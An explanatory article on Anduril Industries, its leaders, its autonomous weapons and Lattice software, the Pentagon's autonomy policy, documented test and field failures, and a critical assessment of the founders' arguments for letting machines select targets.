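# Anduril's founders and executives on autonomous weapons

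## Anduril, its leaders and the meaning of "autonomous weapon"

Anduril Industries is an arms company based in Costa Mesa, California. Palmer Luckey, Trae Stephens, Brian Schimpf, Matt Grimm and Joe Chen founded it in 2017. The company makes surveillance towers, drones, missiles, uncrewed submarines and an uncrewed fighter jet, and it builds them around Lattice, its software for combining sensor data, identifying objects and directing machines. The US Department of Defense is among its largest customers.

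Anduril's leaders are some of the best-known public advocates of artificial intelligence in weapons. The dispute over what they build is mostly about how much of the decision to attack may be handed from a person to a machine. People on every side use the word "autonomous" loosely, which makes the dispute harder to follow.

### Who runs the company

Luckey is Anduril's best-known founder. He created the Oculus Rift virtual reality headset, sold his company to Facebook, and left Facebook in March 2017. He says that Facebook fired him for supporting Donald Trump, which Facebook denies. He told Fortune (2024) that he had wanted to prove he "wasn't a one-hit wonder", and that his investors steered him away from making another headset because they feared it would turn into a feud with Facebook.

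Anduril's chief executive is Schimpf, an engineer who came from the data analytics company Palantir, though journalists often give Luckey the title. One version of the headline on *Anduril bets $3.7 billion on a giant submarine factory* (Udinmwen, 2026) did so as recently as October 2026. A week after that headline, Schimpf answered questions on CNBC as chief executive (Dina, 2026, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*). Luckey is the company's main public voice, but his remarks about AI and war are not automatically company policy.

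Stephens is executive chairman of Anduril and a partner at Founders Fund, the venture capital firm that supplied Anduril's seed money. He too worked at Palantir, and after the 2016 election he served on Trump's transition team for the Defense Department. Christian Brose, the president and chief strategy officer, is not a founder. He ran the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee under John McCain and then wrote *The Kill Chain* (2020), named after the military term for the steps from detecting a target to attacking it and checking the result. Grimm is chief operating officer, and Chen came from Oculus. Both have played a smaller part in the public argument about autonomy.

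### How Anduril makes money, and what its leaders stand to gain

Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal* traces the business to an idea Luckey and Stephens had discussed for years, which was to develop products in-house and sell them off the shelf without waiting for the Pentagon to commission them. Older arms contractors often work under "cost-plus" contracts, in which the government pays the contractor's costs and adds a fee. If a missile expected to cost $100 million to develop ends up costing $150 million, and the fee is $8 million, the government pays $158 million. A company that develops the missile with its own money gets nothing back until somebody buys it.

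That gives Anduril a reason to work fast and cheaply, and to persuade governments that they need the kind of thing it has already built. Public advocacy by its leaders helps with that persuasion. But Anduril also takes government development money, as older contractors do. In January 2024, for example, the US Air Force hired it and four other companies to work on collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters.

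"Its own money" has largely meant money from Anduril's investors. In May 2026 the company raised $5 billion in a round that doubled its valuation to $61 billion. *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026) reported in July that Anduril was discussing another round at a much higher valuation, though a spokesperson said the company had not decided anything. In October the company let current and former employees sell up to about $1.3 billion of their shares at a valuation of about $90 billion, a figure Anduril confirmed.

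Revenue in 2025 was $2.2 billion. The workforce doubled that year, and in 2026 it stood at about 7,000.

So buyers in October were paying roughly 41 times the previous year's revenue. Jeans and Wang put Lockheed Martin's value at $130 billion, less than twice its annual sales. At that price, Anduril's buyers are betting that its sales will multiply, and much of what it sells is machines that need few people to run them. A law requiring a person to approve every shot would shrink the advantage of such machines, and presumably the market for them. Anduril's leaders therefore have a financial interest in whether such a law passes, though this doesn't show that their arguments are wrong.

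Anduril's leaders are also investing in crewed vessels. In October 2026 Anduril said it would put $3.7 billion into a shipyard near Baltimore that will make parts for crewed Virginia-class submarines. The Navy awarded it a contract worth up to $2.9 billion, with payments that depend on demonstrated production. Brose told reporters that the main focus was submarine parts, not new drones (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anduril to build $3.7bn Baltimore shipyard for Navy submarine parts*).

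The timing of the shipyard deal drew attention because Luckey had just become an adviser to the Pentagon, Anduril's customer. At the end of September, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a study of future warfare called Project Meridian. *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026) reported that Luckey would take part alongside Elon Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. They have 120 days, according to *Project Meridian* (Stanciuc, 2026), so their findings are due in late January 2027. The study covers automated and AI-powered weapons, and *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) pointed out that Anduril and Musk's SpaceX could profit from the study's recommendations.

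The Pentagon replied that there was "really nothing to see here", and Schimpf told CNBC that Anduril wins contracts on the merits. They may well be right about the shipyard. A deal of that size takes far longer than a week to negotiate, so the coincidence of dates proves little. The study is more worrying, because a man with a large stake in autonomous weapons is advising the Pentagon on whether it needs more of them.

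Demand was already growing. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, found that Pentagon contracts with technology companies specializing in AI have grown exponentially, particularly since 2020, with Palantir and Anduril in the lead. Hegseth also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months after he proposed it, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it more firmly (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

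### From watchtowers to warheads

Anduril started with border surveillance, not weapons. In June 2017 its executives approached the Department of Homeland Security and offered to do this work cheaply, and a year later they were testing sensor towers on a Texas rancher's land. Customs and Border Protection, the agency that polices the border, signed contracts in 2020 worth $25 million and $36 million and planned to have 200 towers by 2022. The towers are unarmed; they detect people and vehicles and alert an agent.

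Steven Levy, who wrote about Anduril for Wired in 2018, says the company told him explicitly that year that it would not build lethal weapons.

By 2019 Anduril had delivered the Anvil, a small quadcopter that rams other drones out of the air, to the American and British militaries. Most people would call the Anvil a weapon, though it targets machines and the original version carried no explosive. In April 2021 Anduril bought Area-I, the maker of a tube-launched drone called the Altius. In autumn 2022 it announced its first explosive weapon, an Altius with a warhead. This was a loitering munition, a drone that can circle an area before it strikes. An explosive Anvil followed in October 2023. By the following summer, according to Michigan Public (2024), Schimpf was calling wartime Ukraine a hard place to operate and saying that Anduril designs its AI weapons for quick updates as conditions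 change.

Levy asked Stephens about the reversal in a 2024 Wired interview. Stephens answered that Anduril had responded to what it saw in the American military and in the world. He argued that somebody was going to build these weapons anyway, and that Anduril believed it could build them best. He also saw little use in the company setting its own limits when the elected government was already setting them.

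This position is coherent, but it explains Anduril's current weapons work better than its earlier statement that it wouldn't build weapons, since elected governments were also buying lethal weapons in 2018. A less flattering explanation is that the statement was convenient. An adviser who handled Anduril's communications in those years recalled in Pirate Wires (2024) that young progressives were overwhelmingly hostile to the military, and that many tech workers, investors and reporters found the company's mission repellent. In Sourcery's *Trae Stephens on Anduril's Origins, Palantir DNA, Just War Theory*, Stephens said that defense technology was "incredibly unpopular" when the company was founded. Anduril was making watchtowers, so a promise not to build lethal weapons would have required no sacrifice and might have helped it hire. This is a guess about motive, but Levy reports that the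 commitment lasted about four years.

If the government draws the line, as Stephens says, then it matters a good deal where the line is.

### One drone, three kinds of control

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A missile that steers itself toward a ship that a sailor has chosen doesn't qualify, because the sailor selected the target. An unarmed submarine that navigates alone for a month isn't an autonomous weapon either, although Anduril would call it autonomous, and in ordinary English it is.

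A drone with a warhead might circle over a road, searching for tanks, and its software might classify one of the vehicles below as a tank.

Suppose the drone now sends a picture to a soldier and waits. If the soldier approves, it attacks, and if nobody answers, it keeps circling. This drone has a human in the loop, which means a person must approve each attack before it happens.

Suppose instead that the drone sends the same picture and begins its attack, and the soldier has ten seconds to call it off. This is called having a human on the loop, which means the system can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the soldier is looking at another screen and doesn't call off the attack, the drone hits the tank.

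Or suppose the drone sends no picture, perhaps because the enemy is jamming the radio. It finds the tank and strikes it with no human in the loop or on the loop, and the soldier learns about it afterwards.

Under the Pentagon's definition, which DefenseScoop (2023) quoted, the drone is an autonomous weapon if it can attack without waiting for the soldier's approval, even if the soldier is watching and ready to abort. The definition includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override but which need no further input once activated. An official who promises that a human will always supervise could therefore still allow autonomous weapons.

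The Pentagon classifies a drone as semi-autonomous if it attacks only the tank, or the particular group of tanks, that a soldier selected, even if it flies the last few miles with no radio link. Anduril's Bolt-M, a munition small enough for a backpack, can work this way. The operator picks the target and the angle of attack, and the drone then flies itself to the target and strikes it.

### What the Pentagon's policy requires

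The American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Most of the remaining requirements concern testing and responsibility. Developers must verify the hardware and software, and the weapon has to perform reliably under realistic conditions. According to a Department of Defense summary, those who authorize, direct or operate the weapon must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Senior officials must also give some autonomous weapons an extra review before formal development and again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, as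 are certain human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships with people on them against sudden or massed attack. The exemption for defensive systems matters to Anduril because it sells counter-drone systems.

The directive sets out how the military can get autonomous weapons approved and does not ban them. Nor does it require a human in the loop, because "judgment over the use of force" is broader than approval of each shot. A commander who chooses the stretch of road, the hour and the type of target before launching a drone has arguably exercised judgment, even if nobody sees the target before the drone strikes it. The directive does not specify how much judgment is "appropriate". It also excludes some systems, including mines, cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms such as Anduril's border towers.

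Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, complained that the revision kept the vague wording of 2012 and made it easier for the United States to go on developing and acquiring them. The directive's defenders also say the wording changed little. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing program, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". In an annotated copy of the directive, the think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the phrase about human judgment had not changed and that altering it would have been very significant, since American diplomats have built their position at the United Nations around it.

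The 2023 definitions appear to have still been in force in the summer of 2026. In July of that year, Tan (2026) argued for updating them in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and complained that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The pressure since then has been to move faster. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that in November Hegseth issued a corrected version of a memo intended to shorten the Pentagon's slow process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. These weapons are one of Anduril's main lines of business.

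## How Lattice and Anduril's weapons work, and how they have performed

What Lattice does is easiest to see in counter-drone defense, because the whole sequence takes about a minute and the target usually has nobody aboard. In *How AI Is Changing Warfare*, an interview with a16z, one of Anduril's investors, Schimpf said the founders expected the next 20 or 30 years of military technology to consist mostly of cheap autonomous machines and more sensors. They invested in Lattice to make sense of all that information.

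### One interception, step by step

Suppose a small drone carrying explosives is flying toward an army base. The example is invented and simplified.

Lattice combines readings from different sensors, a process called sensor fusion. Radar tends to measure distance well and direction less well. At 3 km, an error of one degree puts an object about 52 meters to one side of its true position. A camera gives a precise direction but very little idea of distance. When both detect something, Lattice has to determine whether it is the same object. If it is, the software merges the readings into one record, called a track, which holds the object's position, speed and heading. It then predicts where the object will be a moment later, compares the prediction with the next reading and corrects the track. When the matching goes wrong, one drone can appear on the screen as two, or two drones as one.

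Next the software classifies the object by comparing its shape, movement and perhaps radio signals with those of known drones, birds and aircraft. The resulting label is an estimate, since a large bird and a small quadcopter can look much alike on radar. Lattice then proposes a response, such as sending a particular interceptor.

A human in the loop decides at this stage whether to launch the interceptor, while a human on the loop can call it off until shortly before impact. With neither, people made their last decision when they switched the system on and set the rules for what it may attack. The interceptor flies toward its predicted meeting point with the drone, based on the track, and its own sensor guides it over the last stretch. Finally, somebody checks whether the drone is down.

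The person who approves the launch mostly sees a symbol, a label and perhaps some video, all prepared by the software. If Lattice has mislabelled a light aircraft as a drone and the video is poor, that person's approval offers less protection than it seems to.

### How long a person has to decide

Anduril sells Lattice largely on speed. In a release published by ASDNews as *Anduril Selected for US Army's Integrated Battle Command System* (2025), the company argued that existing command systems cannot process data or make decisions fast enough to stop attacks by many autonomous machines.

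A propeller-driven attack drone flying at a plausible 45 meters per second would reach a target 3 km away in about 67 seconds. At 250 meters per second, which is closer to the speed of a cruise missile, it would take 12 seconds.

The person doesn't get all of that time. Suppose the defenders want to hit the object at least 1 km from the base. The software takes 5 seconds to build and classify the track, and the interceptor takes 3 seconds to launch and 17 to fly that kilometer. The slow drone takes 44 seconds to cover the first 2 km, so the person has 19 seconds, enough to look at a picture and press a button. But if five drones arrive together and one person approves each interception in turn, the person has less than 4 seconds per drone.

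The fast object covers the same 2 km in 8 seconds, but this interceptor needs 20, so removing the person would not save the base. The defenders need a faster interceptor, or sensors that can detect the object from about 12 km away, which would give the person the same 19 seconds as before. The argument from speed is therefore strongest when many drones come at once. For a single fast object, better sensors may help as much as removing the person.

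The Army is buying Lattice to counter many drones at once. Anduril promised in its release that Lattice would automate fire control and let one operator manage several threats at the same time. This requires fewer soldiers, but it leaves the operator less attention for each decision.

### Where the last human decision falls

Anduril's interceptors let a person decide fairly late whether to destroy a target. With the Anvil quadcopter, a person usually confirms the target before the drone steers itself into it. Roadrunner is a larger, jet-powered interceptor that takes off vertically and can fly back and land if it isn't used. An operator can therefore launch it early toward a suspicious object and decide later whether to destroy the object. This is an advantage for human control, because with a missile that can't return, the operator has to decide before launch.

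With the Bolt-M, the operator decides earlier, because the drone can complete the attack on its own once it has its target. If a family car then pulls up beside the target, the operator can intervene only by noticing the car and getting an order through to the drone.

The reason for this design is jamming. An ordinary remotely piloted drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands in return. A jammer floods the drone's receiver with radio noise, so the commands no longer get through and the drone drifts, lands or crashes. A drone with enough computing power on board can compare each new camera image with the target the operator marked, and steer to keep that target in the center of the picture. The jammer can't interrupt this, because no radio signal is involved. Satellite navigation also relies on radio, so the drone needs another way to find its position. But jamming can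 still prevent the operator from calling off the attack, so a human on the loop can intervene only while the link works.

The armed Altius stretches the gap further. Some models can fly for hours, so much more can change between launch and strike.

Fury, also called the YFQ-44A, is Anduril's uncrewed jet for the collaborative combat aircraft program. Air Force officials have said that people will authorize the use of weapons, but how that works in practice will depend on the mission software and the rules of engagement rather than the airframe. Another company may write that software. When the Air Force awarded production contracts to Anduril and General Atomics in June 2026, it kept three other firms competing for the autonomy system, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics*.

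### What happened at the border

The border towers have the longest public record of any Anduril product. According to a Customs and Border Protection description collected by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, a tower's radar detects movement and a camera turns toward it. Software then classifies what the camera picks up.

Levy's 2018 article in Wired reported that Anduril's system helped agents catch 55 people in ten weeks in Texas and ten people in 12 days near San Diego. Nobody counted the people who walked past unnoticed, so the detection rate can't be calculated. *A 10 Million Scarecrow* (2021) described the system as "relatively unproven" and reported that the agency still had not worked out how to measure success after 15 years of trying.

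In *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance*, MIT Technology Review journalists O'Donnell and Guo (2026) approached the question by counting deaths. They opened with José Morales Bernal, who crossed into New Mexico in April 2024 within range of three surveillance towers. All three were Anduril's, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that summarized the investigation. Landfill workers noticed Morales before the Border Patrol did, and he died of exposure 360 feet from the nearest tower.

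The journalists compared nearly 4,000 places where human remains were found with the positions of nearly 600 towers. They counted more than 1,050 deaths within range of a tower between 2015 and early 2026. Anduril, Elbit Systems and General Dynamics had all built towers with deaths in range. More than 110 of the deaths were within range of the autonomous towers that Anduril has built since 2021. These counts can't be used to rank the manufacturers, because Anduril's towers have stood for less time and in different places.

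A death within range of a tower also doesn't prove that the tower failed to detect the person. Current and former Border Patrol agents and officials told the journalists that algorithms had misclassified groups of people as cattle, but also that too few agents were available to answer alerts. The cattle errors are more worrying for a company that sells classification software. But the investigation covered towers from three companies, so the errors may not all have been Anduril's.

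Terrain also affects what the towers can see. *Media Monitor* reported that journalists counted at least 138 cases around San Diego in four years in which human remains lay within range of a tower, and estimated that a camera would have had a clear view in more than half of them. One of the people who died there, Graciela Gómez Hernández, was 1.4 miles from an Anduril tower in September 2025, but a hill stood in between, so it is hard to blame the tower's software for her death.

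Anduril replied, fairly, that Customs and Border Protection operates the towers once it has them, and that a death nearby does not mean a tower missed a detection. The agency said it evaluates the technology on detection, how well it coordinates its response, agents' safety and mission outcomes. But sources told the journalists that it has never audited deaths near the towers, and it typically deletes footage after 30 days unless somebody opens an internal review (*Media Monitor* also covered these findings). As a result, most of the evidence that could show whether Anduril's software was at fault no longer exists. The Border Patrol had 803 towers in June 2026 and expects to have 2,300 by 2034.

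### Four hits out of four at Yuma

The Army's choice of Lattice is more encouraging. In October, Ames (2025) announced in *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* that Anduril had won a competition for counter-drone fire control, the software that directs weapons at their targets. An Army product manager said the competition had tested the technology rigorously in a realistic environment, but the announcement gave no scores.

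A month later, DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025) quoted Anduril's account of a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Anduril said that Lattice had connected within hours to a sensor and a weapon the company had not been told about in advance, and that its live-fire interceptions had "achieved four out of four kills".

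Four hits out of four is a good result, but the sample is very small. A system that hits half the time would hit all four targets in one test out of 16. If the four shots were independent, the result rules out only true success rates below about 47%, by the usual 95% standard. The quoted account also omits how fast the targets flew and whether anybody was jamming. The Army presumably saw more than it published, so its choice is decent evidence that Lattice beat its competitors, but it doesn't show how often Lattice would stop a drone in a war.

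### Failures at sea, in the air and in Ukraine

In the autumn of 2025, several news organizations reported on Anduril's failures. In October, Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system very high risk* (2025) covered an Army memo describing the system as very high risk. More damaging reports followed in late November.

The most serious failure involved Lattice itself. In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that ran on the software, and more than a dozen rejected their inputs and idled in the water, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Crews towed boats to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. The Wall Street Journal saw the follow-up report, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reprinted the relevant passage. Four sailors warned of safety violations and of "misguidances" by Anduril,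 and wrote that without an immediate fix there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life". The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

Stopping is a sensible default for a machine that can't process its orders, but a boat that stops in the path of other vessels is still dangerous.

During an Air Force test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in November 2025, an Altius drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second spiraled down in a separate test. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites an Air Force test summary for both crashes. Reuters could not determine how many Altius flights fail overall. An Anduril spokesperson called the crashes "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and cited more than 2,000 hours of Altius flight, but did not give the results of those flights. On the day of the demonstration, the Pentagon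 announced another purchase of Altius drones worth up to $50 million.

Ukraine was a harder test than any of these because Russia was actively jamming. Early in the war, Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones, which struggled with electronic warfare. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how jamming and terrain could affect flight plans. Anduril sent about 100 Altius drones in 2023. razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* reported that these often lost communications and could not strike their targets, and that the SBU, Ukraine's security service, gave up on them in 2024.

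Luckey gave a more favorable account in March 2025, saying that Altius drones had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. That month Britain announced a £30 million contract to send Ukraine more of them, and its Defence Ministry later said the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with the drones it received. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment on the drones' performance. The SBU and the navy may both be right, since they could have used different versions against different defenses. But nobody has published a combat hit rate for the Altius, and the favorable accounts come from its seller and a government that arranged the supply.

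### Anduril's replies

*Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, by Martin Chomsky, quotes much of Anduril's long reply. "We do fail … a lot," the company wrote, calling failure an essential part of progress. It said that it runs thousands of tests a year and that it had fixed the fault in the boats before testing resumed. It conceded that the Altius and Ghost had struggled early in the war, when jamming left many drones with hit rates of 10 to 15 percent. It said that the redesigned Ghost X later met new performance standards in Ukraine and in the US government's own jamming tests, and that a US brigade with Ghost X had performed "300 percent more effectively" in an exercise than units without it. It is not clear what that percentage measures.

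Luckey and Schimpf were more combative. Luckey complained that the Journal had made a scandal of a fire that covered 0.0002% of a test site. He said Camp Pendleton, a Marine base, has more than 200 fires a year while using mature weapons (TBPN Digest, *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece*, 2025). Schimpf blamed established contractors, who he said would "fight dirty" against a company that threatens them (Albergotti, *Anduril CEO*, 2025).

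The defense of testing is mostly right. A company that never crashed a prototype would be testing too gently, and an outsider can't infer a failure rate from a few crashes. But it doesn't apply to the drones in Ukraine, which were used in combat, and Anduril has described the Altius as battle-ready. The sailors complained about the company's guidance as well as its software. Schimpf's theory about competitors may explain who called the reporters, but the test summary and the follow-up report came from the military.

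Anduril also argued that "an 85 percent solution" delivered now is better than a perfect one that arrives too late. That reasoning is sound for a reconnaissance drone, but with a weapon that selects its own targets, it matters a great deal whether the other 15 percent is duds or hits on the wrong people.

### Fury so far

Fury's record consists of engineering milestones. A mechanical failure damaged its engine in a ground test in August 2025, according to razomua.media. The jet first flew on October 31, in California, and OECD's *Anduril's YFQ-44A Autonomous Combat Drone Completes First Flight Test* (2025) described the flight as semi-autonomous. The Air Force awarded the production contracts in June 2026, along with contracts for mission software (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). By the end of July, the first Fury built in Ohio had left the production line,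 and General Atomics was starting on its competing jet (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*).

By September, Fury had flown alongside crewed F-35 fighters, but Newdick (2026) reported in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* that Anduril was still working toward a true demonstration of crewed and uncrewed jets operating as a team. A day later, Newdick (2026) reported in *YFQ-44A Fury Has Been Fit Checked With Air-To-Ground Munitions* that the jet had undergone a fit check, which establishes that a weapon fits on the aircraft, with weapons for attacking ground targets.

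This is quick progress for a combat jet. It is evidence that Anduril can build and fly the aircraft, but it provides very little information about how the jet would choose a target.

### Telling soldiers from civilians

The trials so far have tested whether the machines fly, detect objects and hit other machines. None measured how often an Anduril weapon would mistake a civilian for a combatant, and the company does not appear to have published a test that does.

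Evaluators could test the software by showing it thousands of scenes in which they already know who is a combatant, then counting both the civilians it marks as targets and the combatants it misses. The scenes would have to include dust, darkness and people trying to fool the camera.

The border towers come closest to identifying lawful targets, since they at least classify people. A good enough camera can capture the difference between a person and a cow, but a farmer with a rifle can look just like a fighter. A soldier who drops his weapon and raises his hands is no longer a lawful target, even though he wears the same uniform. When an operator picks the target, as with the Bolt-M, the operator still mostly judges whether it is lawful. When a drone searches for targets by itself, the software has to make that judgment.

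## The leaders' arguments for autonomous weapons, and the replies

Luckey would let software make that judgment wherever it does better than the alternative. In *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, a TED talk and Q&A, Luckey (2025) made four arguments, some much better than others, that he and his colleagues have since repeated in various forms.

### A mine that can recognize a school bus

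An ordinary land mine explodes under whatever sets it off. Luckey sees no "moral high ground" in refusing to use AI if AI would let a mine tell a school bus full of children from Russian armor. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Armies already use weapons, such as mines, that attack without anybody choosing the victim.
2. AI could make some of these weapons kill fewer civilians.
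3. If two weapons do the same military job, an army should use the one that kills fewer civilians.
4. So an army shouldn't refuse AI merely because a machine would then decide whom to attack.

The argument is hard to fault when applied to mines, because if an army is going to mine a road anyway, children who travel on it are better off if the mines are smart.

But a better mine is very different from a drone that hunts people. The comparison also makes AI look better than it otherwise might, because a mine is about the least discriminating weapon there is. A soldier could instead watch the road and set off the charge by hand, and the software would then have to discriminate better than the soldier. Commanders may also use a weapon more freely once they trust it. If the new mine is 95% less likely to destroy a bus that drives over it, but commanders respond by laying 50 times as many mines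 on roads that buses use, they will destroy two and a half times as many buses.

The UN secretary-general has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". In CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military* (May 2025), Luckey said he likes to ask such critics whether NATO should carry squirt guns, and that the real choice is between "smart weapons and dumb weapons". His two options leave out smart weapons that require a person's approval.

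Luckey went further on Fox News in December 2025, saying that life-and-death decisions are too "morally fraught" not to use the best technology available, whatever it is, according to Thubron in *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*. That argument supports using AI to choose targets only if AI is better at it. Critics doubt that it is, and settling the question would take error rates. Peter Asaro, who studies the ethics of technology at The New School and speaks for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, asked for Anduril's rates in a CNN interview quoted in Stanford CIS's *Palmer Luckey's second act*. He added that outsiders can't know them without testing the system.

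A more serious version of the argument starts from human failings. Its supporters, as Catholic Review describes them, think autonomous weapons could spare noncombatants and might even prevent another My Lai, the 1968 massacre in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. Machines don't panic or take revenge. Human Rights Watch has long replied that they don't feel compassion either, so an army of machines would lack a soldier's reluctance to kill. My Lai gives some support to both sides. Machines would have felt no rage that day, but if given murderous orders, none would have intervened as the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson did when he landed between the soldiers and some of the surviving villagers.

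Luckey gave his best answer after the TED talk, when he said the right approach is to go "problem by problem", asking whether each use is ethical and whether people are taking responsibility for it. This is sensible, but it is a much weaker position than his slogans, since someone could accept it and still reject nearly every autonomous weapon aimed at people.

### Weapons that already fire without approval

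When journalists warn Luckey not to open Pandora's box, he replies that militaries have used autonomous weapons for decades. The US Navy's Aegis system can lock on to targets and fire by itself. Close-in guns shoot down missiles that get near a ship, and anti-radiation missiles home in on enemy radar. Luckey reasons that if militaries may use these weapons, then a machine may attack without a person approving each shot, and it is too late to object in principle.

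The examples do refute the position that no machine should ever fire without human approval. Hardly anybody wants to leave ships defenseless against missiles. But a close-in gun fires only at fast objects heading for a warship, over a small patch of sea, for a short time, with a crew standing by. An anti-radiation missile looks for a radar signal, which a school bus doesn't emit.

The International Committee of the Red Cross relies on this kind of difference. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, and restricting the others by type of target, area, duration and the presence of civilians. Most of Luckey's examples could probably meet these conditions. His mine might too, if it attacked only armored vehicles and civilians stayed well away.

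Even in narrow settings, these systems have been involved in fatal mistakes. In 2003 an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and its crew fired, killing both airmen. In 1988 the cruiser Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Luckey could fairly cite the second case in support of his position, because Aegis had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but sailors under stress reported that it was descending.

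Brose concedes much of what the critics want here. In *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*, a New York Times interview, Douthat (2026) asked him where the moral line lies. Brose said that a machine sent out to hunt targets should face "a far higher bar" than one defending a base. A defender who waits for human approval may lose the people under attack. If Brose is right, decades of experience with ship defenses provide rather little evidence about a drone that goes looking for tanks.

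### One operator, many machines

Luckey says the people who ask why everything can't be flown by remote control are usually not technical. He argues that a big war would involve too many machines for each to have its own operator, and that an enemy who cut the radio link would disable them all. He told CBS News that he wants one person to command 100 aircraft. Schimpf made a similar point in George and Schimpf's *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril* (2025). He said that somebody with a joystick still flies each Predator drone, and that shooting down a small drone often takes three people because the radar, the camera and the weapon are separate systems.

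So the machines must be able to act by themselves, but most of what they do alone is flying, navigating and searching, and a person can still approve each strike. Suppose one operator oversees 100 aircraft, and each finds a possible target once every two hours. The operator gets a request every 72 seconds on average, which is tedious but manageable. If all 100 find something in the same ten minutes, the operator has six seconds for each. The number of aircraft is by itself a reason to remove the person only when the fighting is very intense, and even then an army could add operators.

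A six-second approval is a weak safeguard. Testimony published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns against assuming that a human in the loop is automatically a failsafe. Douthat raised the same worry with Brose, describing a soldier who approves whatever the AI recommends because nobody wants to say no to it. Brose answered that he could imagine using lethal autonomous weapons inside what the military calls an area of active hostilities, where the United States has warned civilian ships and aircraft to stay out. This might work on the open ocean, but it would work badly in a city, where many people can't leave and civilians who stay keep their legal protection.

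Luckey's argument from jamming is better than his argument from numbers. The broadcaster GPB reported in 2024 that Russian jamming was making Ukraine's remotely piloted drones useless, and that Anduril's drones could search for Russian tanks without guidance after launch. Yet in May 2026, after about two more years of jamming, Brose told Douthat that skilled pilots were still flying drones into their targets in Ukraine and that he didn't see much automation there yet. One reason is that both armies now use drones that trail a thin optical fiber, which jammers can't affect. Brose expects more automation if Ukraine sends large numbers of drones deep into Russia, which is too far for a fiber to reach.

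For uncrewed jets, Brose's other solution is to keep a crewed fighter close enough to stay in contact with them despite the jamming. He called this a "necessity" for using the technology ethically. Luckey says every Anduril weapon has a "kill switch" that lets a person intervene, but a jammer can block the switch if it works by radio.

The argument is much harder to answer underwater, because radio barely penetrates seawater. Luckey described a months-long mission in which Anduril's Dive XL submarine listens for particular sounds and then runs, hides or follows, but he did not list attacking among its responses.

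### Would it deter China?

The TED talk opens with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the United States uses up its precision munitions in eight days. Luckey's argument for preventing it has four steps:

1. Countries go to war only when they disagree about who would win.
2. The United States can't match China's numbers by traditional means. Luckey says China has 232 times its shipbuilding capacity.
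3. Autonomous weapons are cheap to mass-produce and need few people, so they could defeat an invasion anyway.
4. China would see this and would not invade.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey defended something close to the first premise in *The Causes of War* (1973). The premise is incomplete, because a country that expects its position to get worse may attack early. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), Luckey said it would take about ten years to do the really interesting things with the Navy. During those years, China could conclude that it had better invade before its position gets worse.

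The premise also raises a problem specific to autonomous weapons. China can count American ships in satellite pictures, but it can't see how well a drone's software would cope with jamming. If Luckey's theory is right, weapons whose quality outsiders can't judge should make rivals more likely to disagree about who would win.

China can mass-produce drones too, and Luckey told the same interviewer that developing a product there costs perhaps a tenth of what it costs in America. With more factories, China may have little reason to fear a contest of cheap machines. The best reply is that China has to carry an army across the strait and hold an island, while the defenders mainly have to sink ships. Brose doubts that robots could take and hold ground by themselves, which would make cheap machines more useful to Taiwan than to China. This reply seems right, but it supports having large numbers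 of cheap weapons, including ones that people aim. Luckey again needs the jamming argument to show that the weapons must pick their own targets.

Critics also worry that cheap, crewless weapons make war easier to start. Schimpf told George that the "political cost of engaging" falls if fighting puts no American troops at risk, but he argued that this deters aggressors. Both effects could be real, since a president who can help Taiwan without risking soldiers is a more credible protector but can also start a bad war elsewhere more easily. Schimpf told Axios in 2024 that robots will "never" wage wars alone, because the aim of war is to force people to give in. So a war in which one side loses only machines can still kill many people on the other.

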